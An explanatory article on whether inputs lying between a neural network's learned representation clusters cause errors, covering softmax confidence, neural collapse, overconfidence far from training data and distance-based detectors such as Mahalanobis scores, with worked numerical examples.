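# Do inputs that fall between learned clusters make AI systems unreliable, and how can they be detected?

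## Clusters, the space between them, and three claims to test

A neural network that sorts images or sentences turns each input into a list of numbers before it gives an answer. Training makes the lists for similar inputs more alike, so they form clusters. Some inputs end up in the space between two clusters, and these may be the ones on which AI systems fail. If so, a system could detect them and pass them to a person instead of answering. But "between" has more than one meaning, and an input's position may cause a failure or only be correlated with it.

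### A handwritten figure inside a network

If the two upper strokes of a handwritten 4 meet, it can also be read as a 9. Researchers have long tested neural networks on digit recognition, usually with the MNIST dataset, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. A network trained on MNIST takes in the brightness of each pixel and passes these values through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The numbers computed for an input at a given layer are the input's *representation* at that layer. They can serve as coordinates, so every image becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has numbers, often several hundred.

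Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, describe a deep network as a filter whose early layers pick up generic features and whose later layers keep the features that help distinguish the training classes and discard most of the rest. By the final hidden layer, the representations of most 4s therefore lie close together and far from those of the 0s. A group of representations that lie closer to one another than to the rest is a *cluster*, and the average representation of all the training 4s is the *class mean* for 4. The hurriedly written digit shares features with both 4s and 9s, so its representation may fall between the two class means.

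One more step turns the representation into an answer. For each digit i the network holds a list of weights w_i, multiplies it with the representation z to get a score w_i·z, and converts the ten scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_i = exp(w_i·z) / [exp(w_0·z) + exp(w_1·z) + … + exp(w_9·z)]

If the model scores the hurriedly written digit 5.0 for 4, 4.8 for 9 and 0 for every other digit, the 4 gets a probability of 0.53 and the 9 gets 0.44. The highest of the ten probabilities is the model's *confidence*, here 0.53. If the score for 9 were only 1.0, confidence in the 4 would be 0.93. The *decision boundary* between 4 and 9 is the set of points where their scores tie for the lead, and the model's answer changes from one to the other there. Many researchers also use the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p_i log p_i, which is zero when one digit has all the probability and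 highest when all ten share it equally.

Low confidence is a good warning sign of error. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) measured how good using the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad input above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Detecting errors by low confidence gave an AUROC of 0.97 for an MNIST classifier and 0.87 for a classifier of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. But the MNIST classifier's average confidence was still 86% on the digits it got wrong, so confidence is more reliable for ranking inputs than as an estimate of the chance of being correct.

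Much of the research on such failures concerns two kinds of input. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* comes from a different source than the training data, such as a picture of a shoe given to a network trained on digits. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err, such as a clear 4 with faint pixel changes that make the network answer 9. Neither definition requires the input to fall between clusters.

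### Three meanings of "between"

The hurriedly written digit is between 4 and 9 in three senses. The model's top two scores are nearly tied, few training digits look like it, and careful readers would disagree about which digit it is. Some other inputs have only one of these properties.

Pearce and colleagues compare two rules for flagging suspect representations, to distinguish those near a decision boundary from those in empty space. The confidence rule flags an input only if it lies closer to a decision boundary than 95% of the training data do. The density rule estimates how dense the training data are in each region and flags inputs that fall outside the clusters. The density rule also flags most of the inputs that the confidence rule flags. The reverse does not hold, because a representation can lie in empty space outside the cluster of 4s and still be well on the 4 side of the boundary.

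Both rules refer to a particular model and its training data, so neither can define ambiguity in the input itself. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) give a definition that can in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*. An input x is truly ambiguous if and only if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c, where P(c | x) is the underlying true probability that x belongs to class c, regardless of any model's output. For a simple subject such as digits, they treat the judgement of people who know it perfectly as equivalent to the underlying truth. They also warn against equating a model's boundary with the set of ambiguous inputs, because the boundary varies between models and ambiguity depends only on the problem. An image on a model's boundary may be a clear 4 or no digit at all.

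Weiss and colleagues searched MNIST and found many images near a boundary that were not ambiguous. They ran an off-the-shelf classifier on the 10,000 test images and searched the 300 with the highest entropy for any that might belong to two classes. By their own subjective judgement, they kept 18, and they thought only a few of those were clearly ambiguous. Some of the remaining 282 were not valid digits, and others were ordinary digits to which the classifier failed to give one clear label. This kind of failure can also happen where there is no gap between clusters. For example, a badly placed boundary can run through a well-populated part of the cluster of 4s, so that the classifier labels perfectly good 4s on the wrong side as 9s.

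A clean case of a gap alone is harder to find, but random noise comes close. Noise isn't a digit, so it isn't ambiguous between digits, and it resembles nothing in the training set. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed noise to their MNIST classifier and got an average confidence of 91%, far from a tie between digits. But they recorded only the outputs, so the noise may have landed inside a digit cluster instead of in empty space.

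*Disguised Queries*, a parable by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates ambiguity with neither a boundary nor a gap. A factory worker sorts blue, furred, egg-shaped objects called bleggs from smooth red cubes called rubes. Bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, except that about 2% of ordinary-looking bleggs also contain palladium. If the two classes are the metals and the worker sees only the outside, every ordinary-looking blegg is truly ambiguous by the definition of Weiss and colleagues, with a probability of 0.98 for vanadium and 0.02 for palladium. Yet it sits in the middle of its cluster, and a good classifier would answer "vanadium" with high confidence. The definition is broad enough to cover both this lopsided case and the even split of the hurried figure.

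### Categories as clusters

The parable uses a picture of categories from Yudkowsky's *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008). Each object is a point in a space whose dimensions are properties, so a robin has coordinates for mass, volume, colour and so on. If the distances between birds match how similar people find them, robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight neighbouring clusters, while penguins and ostriches lie farther out. A listener can still find the right region from a definition such as "feathered flying things", even though it excludes penguins. Yudkowsky credits cognitive psychologists with the term "radial categories" for groupings with clear central members and doubtful outer ones. His example is "mother", which can include an egg donor, a surrogate or an adoptive parent, each with only part of what the word usually combines.

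An object can be halfway between two categories on one property and still clearly belong to one of them. One blegg in the factory is purple, midway between red and blue, but it is egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque like other bleggs, and the senior sorter puts it in the blegg bin without hesitation.

Yudkowsky's space is a way of thinking about objects in the world, whereas a network's representation space has dimensions that come from training and distances that anyone with access to the network can measure. The two spaces may have gaps in different places. Two kinds of object that blend into each other in reality may have empty space between them in the network's space, and two kinds that people easily tell apart may be close together.

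Maxime Riché applies this picture to the behaviour of AI models in *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes*. In one regime, "Inner OOD", each feature of an input has a familiar value but the combination is new, as when the input lies between two populated planes. Riché conjectures that a model may then mix the closest behaviours it learnt in training. When a feature is more extreme than anything in training, the model may keep behaving as it does at the edge of its training data, and when it can extract no relevant information, it may drift towards a baseline response. Riché labels all this speculation and cites a supporting study only for the drift to a baseline.

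Even if the conjecture is right, a mixture can be the correct response, as when a model divides the probability between 4 and 9 for the hastily written digit. But if a driving system has learnt to swerve left around some obstacles and right around others, averaging the two manoeuvres would send it straight into the obstacle.

### Location, prediction and cause

The suspicion about between-cluster inputs contains three separate claims, and evidence for one of them does not carry over to the others.

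The location claim is that failures lie between clusters more often than successes do. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example using a two-dimensional map of the representations in LeNet-4, a small digit-recognition network. Entropy is almost zero in the core of the cluster of 8s. Between the 8s and the 9s, the two digits each get a probability of about 0.5, and the paper describes the model as more prone to misclassification there, although many images decoded from that region still look like plausible digits. However, the map shows the model's uncertainty, not how often it is wrong. Testing the claim also requires counting successes, because failures between clusters support it only if a smaller share of the successes lies there.

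Failures also occur inside clusters. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) examines a network that sorts air-travel requests by what the customer wants. For one kind of request, the network formed a well-separated cluster but still scored badly because it had not linked that cluster to the right output. It also misclassified a request of a rare kind, which had ended up in the wrong cluster.

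The prediction claim is harder to meet because it requires an input's position to predict failures better than the model's own confidence does. Confidence takes no extra computation and already depends on how close the representation lies to a boundary, so a measure of position is worth having only if it improves on confidence. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested a simple measure, the distance from an image's representation to the mean of its predicted class. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a classifier that was right on 92.9% of the test images. Distance detected errors with an AUROC of 0.822, meaning that a random misclassified image lay farther from its predicted class's mean than a random correctly classified one about 82% of the time. Confidence alone reached 0.923. A detector that combined confidence and entropy scored 0.924, and adding distance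 to it lowered the score to 0.881.

In this experiment, misclassified images tended to be far from the class mean, but this distance predicted errors less well than confidence did. The result comes from one network, one training run and unaltered images from the same source as the training data. Distance from the mean also doesn't distinguish images that fall between clusters from other distant images. An image halfway between the cat and dog clusters gets the same score as one equally far from the cat cluster in a direction where there is no other cluster.

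The causal claim is that changing an input's position, or the size of the gap, changes the failure rate when everything else is held fixed. Measuring where failures lie cannot establish this, because a third factor may cause both the position and the failure. Establishing it requires an intervention that changes only the position or the gap, which is hard to achieve. Redrawing the hurried figure until its representation moves into the cluster of 4s also changes what the figure shows. Retraining a network to move its clusters farther apart also changes the rest of the network.

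### Two confounders

The lack of a single right answer can look like an effect of position. If half the people who write a figure like the hurried one mean a 4 and half mean a 9, no classifier can be right about such figures more than half the time on average, wherever it places them. Counting these misses as failures of the model is a mistake, because they come from the ambiguity of the figures.

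The other factor is a shortage of training examples. Inputs between clusters are often rare, so a network learns little about them. The data in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* included far more requests of some kinds than of others. Requests about meals, distances and cities formed no coherent cluster and collapsed into a mixed region, where the network's score on them was close to zero. Having too few examples could explain both why these requests didn't form a cluster and why the network scored so poorly on them.

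A retraining comparison by Weiss and colleagues shows how much each confounder, unfamiliarity and ambiguity, can matter. They generated digits that were deliberately ambiguous between two classes. Networks trained only on ordinary MNIST digits gave the labelled answer first for 42% of these images and had it among their top two answers for 64%. After training that included similar ambiguous images, these figures rose to 53% and 98%. The added training removed most of the errors caused by unfamiliarity, but first-answer accuracy could not rise much above one half because the labels were close to an even split. The comparison measured only the networks' answers, so it doesn't show whether retraining also moved the images to a different place inside the networks.

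## What geometry predicts about the gap between classes

An input's position between two clusters affects the model's answer only through the scores that the last layer computes from that position. In image classifiers trained for long enough, the clusters form such a regular arrangement that we can calculate these scores for every point in the gap.

### Neural collapse

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training images, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is still above zero when the network first classifies every training image correctly, because further training can raise the probability of a correct label from, say, 0.8 towards 1. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning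 training*, kept training networks past this point and found that the activations in the final hidden layer settle into a simple, symmetric arrangement. They called this process *neural collapse* and described it with four properties.

Let C be the number of classes, z the representation of a training image, μ_c the mean of class c, and μ_G the average of all the class means, or the common centre. As training continues:

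- The representations of each class shrink onto their class mean. The within-class covariance Σ_W, which is the average of (z − μ_c)(z − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, tends to zero.
- The class means spread out evenly. As vectors from the common centre, they become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them tends to −1/(C − 1).
- The weights line up with the means. Each w_c becomes a multiple of μ_c − μ_G, with the same multiplier for every class.
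- The network chooses the nearest class mean. The class with the highest score w_c·z + b_c, where b_c is a constant that the network learns for each class, becomes the class with the smallest distance ‖z − μ_c‖.

The even spacing determines the cosine. The C class means add up to zero when measured as vectors from their common centre. If each has length m and every pair has the same cosine, the squared length of their sum is Cm² + C(C − 1)m²·cos, which is zero only if the cosine is −1/(C − 1). The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120 degrees at the centre. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees.

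The nearest-mean rule follows from the even spacing and the aligned weights. With the common centre as the origin, ‖z − μ_c‖² equals ‖z‖² − 2z·μ_c + ‖μ_c‖². ‖z‖² is the same for every class, and so is ‖μ_c‖² if the means have equal length, so the nearest mean has the largest z·μ_c. That class also has the highest score if the weights are parallel to the means.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three architectures, seven image datasets and a range of learning rates. For each architecture and dataset pair, they kept the network with the lowest test error. In these networks, the four properties kept strengthening long after the networks had stopped misclassifying training examples.

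Neural collapse now looks less universal than it did in 2020. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3,900 training runs, mostly with two small architectures on three datasets, that varied the optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes. SGD and Adam produced strong collapse, but AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights in a separate step, did not. In the AdamW run with the best alignment, the clusters were as tight and as evenly spaced as with any other optimiser, but the mismatch between weights and means was 0.49, compared with 0.17 or less for the others. The measures of collapse never reach exactly zero in practice, so Zhao and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree. The nearest-mean rule was the most robust property. It held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, whether or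 not the other properties did.

### From one class mean to another

In a fully collapsed network with ten classes and no constants b_c, with positions measured from the common centre, the score for a class at any class mean is the length of its weight vector times the length of the mean times the cosine of the angle between them. If the two lengths multiply to 9, then at the mean of class A, the score for A is 9 and the score for every other class is 9 × (−1/9) = −1.

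Scores change linearly along a straight line. At a fraction t of the way from the mean of A to the mean of B, the score for A is 9 − 10t, the score for B is 10t − 1, and the other eight classes stay at −1. The softmax formula gives the probability of A:

p_A = exp(9 − 10t) / [exp(9 − 10t) + exp(10t − 1) + 8·exp(−1)]

| Fraction t of the way to B | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of A | Probability of B |
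|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −1 | 0.9996 | below 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 2 | 0.975 | 0.018 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

A representation that has moved 30% of the way towards another class still gets 97.5% confidence. Confidence is below 90% only between 38% and 62% of the way, about a quarter of the line. If inputs were spread evenly along this line, a system that passed inputs with less than 90% confidence to a person would answer about three quarters of them itself.

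The width of this band depends on the product of the lengths of the means and weights, for which 9 is an arbitrary choice. Collapse fixes the directions of the means and weights but not their lengths. If the product doubles to 18, the band shrinks to between 0.445 and 0.555, a little under half its former width. If it halves to 4.5, confidence is below 0.9 from 0.11 to 0.89, but the network would then be only 94% confident even at the class mean.

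Training on cross-entropy tends to increase the scale. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) explains that once a network classifies all its training data correctly, multiplying its scores by an ever larger factor drives the loss to zero. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counteracts this. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) shows that in a simplified model with such a penalty, each collapsed arrangement has a single best scale. So the band of low confidence should be narrower in a network trained for a long time with little weight decay than in one trained with strong weight decay.

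The results vary more away from the straight line between A and B. At the common centre, all ten scores are zero and every class gets a probability of 0.1. The line from A to B doesn't pass through the centre, because its midpoint is two thirds as far from the centre as a class mean is. A representation that moves from the mean of A directly towards the centre keeps a confidence above 0.9 for the first 56% of the distance. Midway between three class means, each of the three classes gets a probability of 0.31.

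Some directions also have no effect on the output. Ten evenly spread class means occupy only nine dimensions. If the representation consists of 512 numbers, the other 503 dimensions are at right angles to every class mean, and therefore to every weight vector. Moving a representation along any of them leaves all ten scores unchanged. The squared distance to each class mean grows by the same amount, so the nearest mean stays the nearest. An input can therefore lie very far from all the training data and still get 99.96% confidence for A. Such an input is in empty space with no boundary nearby, a case that random noise could only approximate. No detector that uses only the output probabilities can detect it.

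Under full collapse the ten weight vectors add up to zero, but Zhao and colleagues found that their sum stays far from zero with AdamW. A similar cancellation limits how much this result weakens the example. A component shared by all ten vectors adds the same amount to every score, and equal additions cancel in the softmax formula, so that part of the misalignment has no effect on confidence. Any other misalignment would shift or tilt the boundary between A and B.

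### Confidence far from the data

If a representation moves from the mean of A away from the common centre, confidence rises further. At twice the mean's distance from the centre, the score for A is 18, the other scores are −2, and the probability of A is about 0.99999998.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a related result for the whole network, from pixels to output. It applies to networks that use piecewise-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, the score for class k is a linear formula, v_k·x + a_k.

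Multiplying an image x by a growing factor α traces a ray through the input space. Each region is convex, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region. The score for class k there is α(v_k·x) + a_k, so the lead of the class with the largest v_k·x grows linearly with α, and its softmax confidence approaches 1. The proof holds for almost every x and requires only that no two classes have identical v_k in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues expect any normally trained network to meet.

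They contrast this with radial basis function networks, in which each score is a sum of contributions from training points, and each contribution shrinks with distance. Far from all the training points, every score approaches zero, so all classes get nearly equal probabilities. High confidence far from the training data therefore results from the architecture and isn't inevitable for classifiers.

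Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, which can't be scaled up forever because a pixel has a maximum brightness. To test how much this matters, they took random noise and increased α until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median α was 1.5 for an MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then forced the scaled noise back into the permitted range of brightness. On each dataset, the classifier still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

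However, this procedure produces unusually harsh noise. On smoothed noise without scaling, average confidence was 46% for the MNIST classifier and 83% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. Within the range of valid images, distance from the data guarantees neither high nor low confidence.

Retraining reduced this overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Hein and colleagues trained their networks to give near-uniform probabilities on noise, including the nearby variants of each noise image that drew the highest confidence. The share of clipped noise images with more than 95% confidence then fell to zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on SVHN. Without the limit on brightness, multiplying an image by a large enough factor still produced 99.9% confidence in every network, as the theorem implies.

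The theorem applies to inputs that move outwards past the clusters, not to inputs between them. Low confidence can therefore identify inputs in the middle of a gap, but it can't be relied on to detect inputs beyond the clusters.

### Collapse on new inputs

Almost everything above describes training images, but a deployed system has to classify new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes two ways new inputs might collapse. In weak test collapse, every new input lands on one of C points, though possibly the wrong one. In strong test collapse, it lands on the point of its most probable true class.

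Under either weak or strong test collapse, no input from the same source as the training data would fall between clusters. Under weak test collapse, even misclassified inputs would land exactly on the point of some class. Under strong test collapse, even a shape that writers intend as a 4 55% of the time and as a 9 45% of the time would land on the point for 4, and the network would be as confident about it as about a clear 4.

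Hui and colleagues argue that strong test collapse is impossible in practice. Their definition requires collapse for training sets of every size, so even a network trained on ten examples would have to sort all new inputs as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but the network would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of points.

Their experiments agree with the argument. They trained three kinds of network on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 until the training loss was close to zero. They measured collapse as the spread within classes divided by the spread between class means. This ratio usually became very small on training images, but it remained clearly above zero on test images in every case. When they increased the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the spread of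 the test images fell and the spread of the training images rose, at least within the time they trained for. More data tightened the clusters for new inputs, but some inputs still fell away from them.

The ratio measures spread in every direction, so it doesn't measure how many test images lie towards another class. Some of the spread may be at right angles to all the class means, where it doesn't affect the answer.

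The nearest-mean rule carries over to new images better than the tight clusters do. Papyan and colleagues compared their networks' answers on test images with those given by the nearest training mean, and the share of disagreements tended towards zero during training. So the boundary between two classes runs roughly halfway between their means where the test images lie, as in the worked example. A misclassified image must usually lie nearer to another class's mean than to its own class's mean. It may be just past the midpoint, where confidence is low, or deep inside the wrong cluster, where confidence is high.

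Some theoretical work on detection assumes that these errors don't happen. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) acknowledge that networks rarely reach perfect collapse, and assume a looser version in which every familiar input lies within a fixed distance of its own class mean, less than half the distance between two means. Under this assumption, every familiar input is closer to its own class mean than to any other, so the nearest-mean rule would never misclassify one. But by the end of training, the CIFAR-100 classifiers of Papyan and colleagues classified 64% to 77% of test images correctly, so on a dataset that hard, a large minority of familiar inputs break the condition.

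Kim and Yoon also point out that the number of dimensions limits the number of classes. C evenly spread class means need at least C − 1 dimensions, so the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, can't form the complete shape in a transformer whose representations have 768 numbers. Training length matters too. Hui and colleagues note that models trained on huge collections of web data often see each example less than once on average. Such models never fit their training data exactly, so they don't show this kind of collapse even on that data.

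### Which inputs reach the gap

The usual explanation of collapse leaves out the inputs. Researchers prove that collapse occurs in the *unconstrained features model*, which treats the representation of each training example as a set of free variables. The optimiser can set these variables to any values, along with the last layer's weights, and the loss is lowest when the representations are collapsed. Kothapalli describes the representations in this model as disconnected from all earlier layers, including the input. The model therefore doesn't distinguish a clear 4 from a hurried 4, because it uses only their labels.

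Critics have called the model too simple, since a real network can't move its representations independently. Súkeník and colleagues partly answer this criticism by proving that in very deep residual networks and transformers with weight decay, the best possible solutions for the whole network come close to those of the simplified model, and collapse becomes tighter as depth grows. But training isn't guaranteed to find these solutions. Two runs by Zhao and colleagues, identical except for one optimiser setting, ended at almost exactly the same training loss but with considerably different degrees of collapse.

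Even knowing exactly how a network arranges its training images would help little in predicting where it places new ones. Under full collapse, 4 and 9 are exactly as far apart as 4 and 0, and Papyan and colleagues infer that no pair of classes should be more prone to confusion than any other. Yet a hastily written 4 looks much more like a 9 than a 0. If a network confuses 4s with 9s more often than with 0s, the cause must be how the earlier layers turn images into positions, or incomplete collapse on new images.

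Even without a theory of the earlier layers, we know that a ReLU network is continuous, so a small enough change in the image causes only a small change in the representation. If someone gradually redraws a 4 as a 9, the representation must move continuously from one cluster to the other, and some of the intermediate drawings must land outside both. The path may be curved, and a very small change in the drawing may be enough to cross the gap. The geometry doesn't predict how often people produce such intermediate figures, because that depends on their handwriting.

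Which gaps exist also depends on the choice of labels. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, animals and objects. If it collapsed completely on new images too, it would map every animal to the same point, so an image that could be a cat or a frog wouldn't fall between clusters. No classifier could recover the ten original classes from these representations with more than 20% accuracy.

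Low training loss favours a position between classes only when identical inputs have different labels. The collapse proof of Súkeník and colleagues assumes that this never happens. Suppose the training set contains the same hurriedly written digit twice, labelled once as a 4 and once as a 9. The network must give both copies the same representation, so it can't place each on its own class mean. Their combined loss, −log p_4 − log p_9, is lowest when each class gets a probability of 0.5. In the worked example, the network comes closest to this at the midpoint, where both probabilities are 0.49. Exact duplicates with different labels may be rare in digit datasets, but they are common in language modelling, where the same words can have many continuations. Súkeník and colleagues cite work that adapts the unconstrained features model to such effectively random labels.

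## How to measure ambiguous membership

A detector has to measure each input's position after the network has processed it, because geometry doesn't determine which inputs land in the gap between two clusters. Two quantities describe that position. *Relative membership* is the input's share in each known cluster, with the shares adding up to one. *Typicality* is how close the input is to any cluster. Most published scores mainly capture one of the two, and several scores with different names contain much the same information.

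### Five points and two numbers

Suppose that a representation consists of only two numbers and that the training data form two equally large clusters, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Each cluster follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution with a variance of one in every direction. In a Gaussian mixture like this, the share of cluster c at a point z is the probability that a data point found there belongs to that cluster:

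r_c(z) = π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) / [π_1 N(z; μ_1, Σ_1) + … + π_C N(z; μ_C, Σ_C)]

Here π_c is the proportion of the data in cluster c, and N(z; μ_c, Σ_c) is the density at z of a Gaussian with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. For these two clusters, the left cluster's share simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(6x)), where x is the horizontal coordinate. The vertical coordinate cancels because moving up or down changes both squared distances by the same amount.

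| Point | Share of the left cluster | Distance to the nearest centre | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | Centre of the left cluster |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.95 | 2.5 | Inner edge of the left cluster |
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 3 | Between the clusters |
| (−3, 6) | 1.00 | 6 | Far above the left cluster |
| (0, 8) | 0.50 | 8.5 | Far from both clusters |

Relative membership alone can't distinguish (0, 0), which lies in the gap between clusters, from (0, 8), which is far from all the data. The points (0, 0) and (−3, 3) are both 3 away from the nearest centre, so distance alone can't show that only (0, 0) has a second cluster nearby.

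A rule that uses both distance and share sorts all five points correctly. A point is unfamiliar if it is more than 4 away from the nearest centre, which is true of only about 0.03% of the clusters' own members. Any remaining point is ambiguous if neither share exceeds 0.9. Under this rule, (−3, 6) and (0, 8) are unfamiliar, (0, 0) is ambiguous and the other two are ordinary. The distance check has to come first because (0, 8) is equally far from both clusters, and its tied shares would otherwise make it ambiguous.

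The result depends heavily on the distance threshold. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) describes the usual practice in OOD research of choosing a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Here, that threshold would be 2.45. Every point where neither share exceeds 0.9 is at least 2.63 from both centres, so all of these points would be classified as unfamiliar and none as ambiguous.

Clusters that are far apart cause the same problem even with a looser threshold. If the centres were at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), the midpoint would be 10 away from both. This is a realistic concern because collapsed networks have narrow clusters with wide gaps. A detector can instead measure the distance from an input to the nearest line segment between two centres. That distance is 0 at the midpoint, however far apart the centres are, and 8 at (0, 8). But the 1,000 classes of ImageNet have 499,500 such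 segments, so a detector might check only the segment between the two nearest centres.

### Scores from the output

The scores that take the least compute use only the output probabilities. Besides the entropy, many detectors use the gap between the highest and second-highest class probabilities, p_(1) − p_(2).

These two scores can disagree. The hurried digit from the opening example had probabilities of 0.53 for 4 and 0.44 for 9, which give a gap of about 0.1 and an entropy of 0.86. Suppose another image also gets 0.53 for 4, but the other nine digits share the rest equally. Its gap is 0.48 and its entropy is 1.71. The first image is more uncertain by the gap, but the second is more uncertain by entropy. The gap is therefore better at finding inputs between exactly two classes, and entropy is better at finding inputs whose remaining probability is spread over many classes.

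Both scores measure relative membership, so neither can detect that an input is far from every class. The energy score, log Σ exp(s_c), where s_c is the class score for class c before the softmax, avoids part of this problem. If every class score falls by 5, the probabilities stay the same but the energy score falls by 5. In the collapsed network with ten classes, the energy score is 9.0 at a class mean, 4.7 midway between two means and 2.3 at the common centre. It still can't detect movement in directions that leave every class score unchanged.

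All these scores need a fixed list of classes. Language models that write free text have none, so researchers sample several answers and cluster them by meaning.

### Relative membership from fitted clusters

The Gaussian-mixture share needs the representations of the training data, from which one estimates the means, covariances and proportions. In the last hidden layer it may add little to the network's own probabilities. If all clusters have the same covariance Σ, the logarithm of each class's Gaussian density contains three terms that depend on the input or the class:

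−½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹z − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first term, zᵀΣ⁻¹z, is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compute the shares. The other two terms form a linear score with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and a constant, so the shares follow the softmax formula exactly. Relative membership misses outliers because the term that cancels is the one that grows as an input moves away from the data.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, inferred from this equivalence that a trained network's representations might follow such Gaussians. The inference is weak, because other distributions can produce the same softmax probabilities. But they also tested this empirically and found that a classifier that picked the nearest Gaussian was about as accurate as the softmax classifier.

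Fuzzy c-means is a clustering method that gives each point a partial membership in every cluster without assuming a Gaussian. The share of cluster c is

u_c(z) = 1 / Σ_j (d_c / d_j)^(2/(m−1))

where d_c is the distance to the centre of cluster c and m, usually 2, controls how soft the division is. The method needs no class labels. It alternates between computing the shares and moving each centre to the weighted average of the data, with u_c^m as the weights, until the centres settle.

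The two methods give different shares at the same point. With m = 2, fuzzy c-means gives the left cluster a share of 0.66 at (−0.5, 0) and 0.67 at (−3, 6), while the Gaussian shares were 0.95 and 1.00. As a point moves far away in any direction, the ratio of its distances to the two centres approaches one, so fuzzy c-means divides it almost equally. A detector that flags even divisions will therefore catch some outliers but wrongly label them as ambiguous.

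### Typicality

The simplest measure of typicality is the ordinary distance to the nearest centre, but clusters are often wider in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

d_c²(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from a cluster's mean relative to the cluster's spread, so a step of 2 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2 counts as a distance of 1. Lee and colleagues scored each input by its smallest squared distance to any class mean, negated so that higher scores mean more typical inputs. The method needs the class means and one shared covariance matrix. *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection* (2022) describes the method as a reasonable approximation to density, which is intractable to estimate directly in a space with many dimensions.

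Müller and Hein found that the Mahalanobis detector can miss many unfamiliar images. They tested SwinV2-B, an image classifier with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, on photographs of objects outside its classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the detector also accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar ones. For a slightly less accurate classifier, it accepted only 31.3%. The lengths of SwinV2-B's representations varied much more than the fitted Gaussians allowed, and short representations got small distances whether or not the image was familiar. Müller and Hein say this also explains why such detectors often miss black or single-colour images, which produce only weak activations.

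Their solution is to divide every representation by its length before fitting the means and covariance. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that this removes the effect of length without adding a setting to tune. The division improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, but the tests used unfamiliar images, not images between clusters. It could make images between clusters harder to detect. In the five-point example, dividing by length turns (−0.5, 0) into (−1, 0), the centre of the left cluster, so even a point very close to the midpoint would look typical. Real clusters rarely lie on opposite sides of the origin like this, particularly after a ReLU layer, which outputs no negative numbers. A team can check whether the division hides between-cluster inputs by applying it to some known ones.

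Two variants of the Mahalanobis score include relative information. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts d_0²(z), the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data together:

d_rel(z) = min_c d_c²(z) − d_0²(z)

In the five-point example, the vertical coordinate cancels again, so (0, 0) and (0, 8) both score 9, and (−3, 0) and (−3, 6) both score −0.9. This distance can't detect outliers in directions where the combined data vary no more than each cluster does.

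Kim and Yoon instead add the variance of the distances across classes to the nearest-class distance. They observed that an ordinary image is close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot, while unfamiliar images have more even distances. With the two example clusters, the variance of the squared distances is 36x², which depends only on the horizontal coordinate, as the Gaussian share does. Their detector therefore uses both kinds of information, but it merges them into one number, so a low score doesn't indicate whether an input is ambiguous or unfamiliar.

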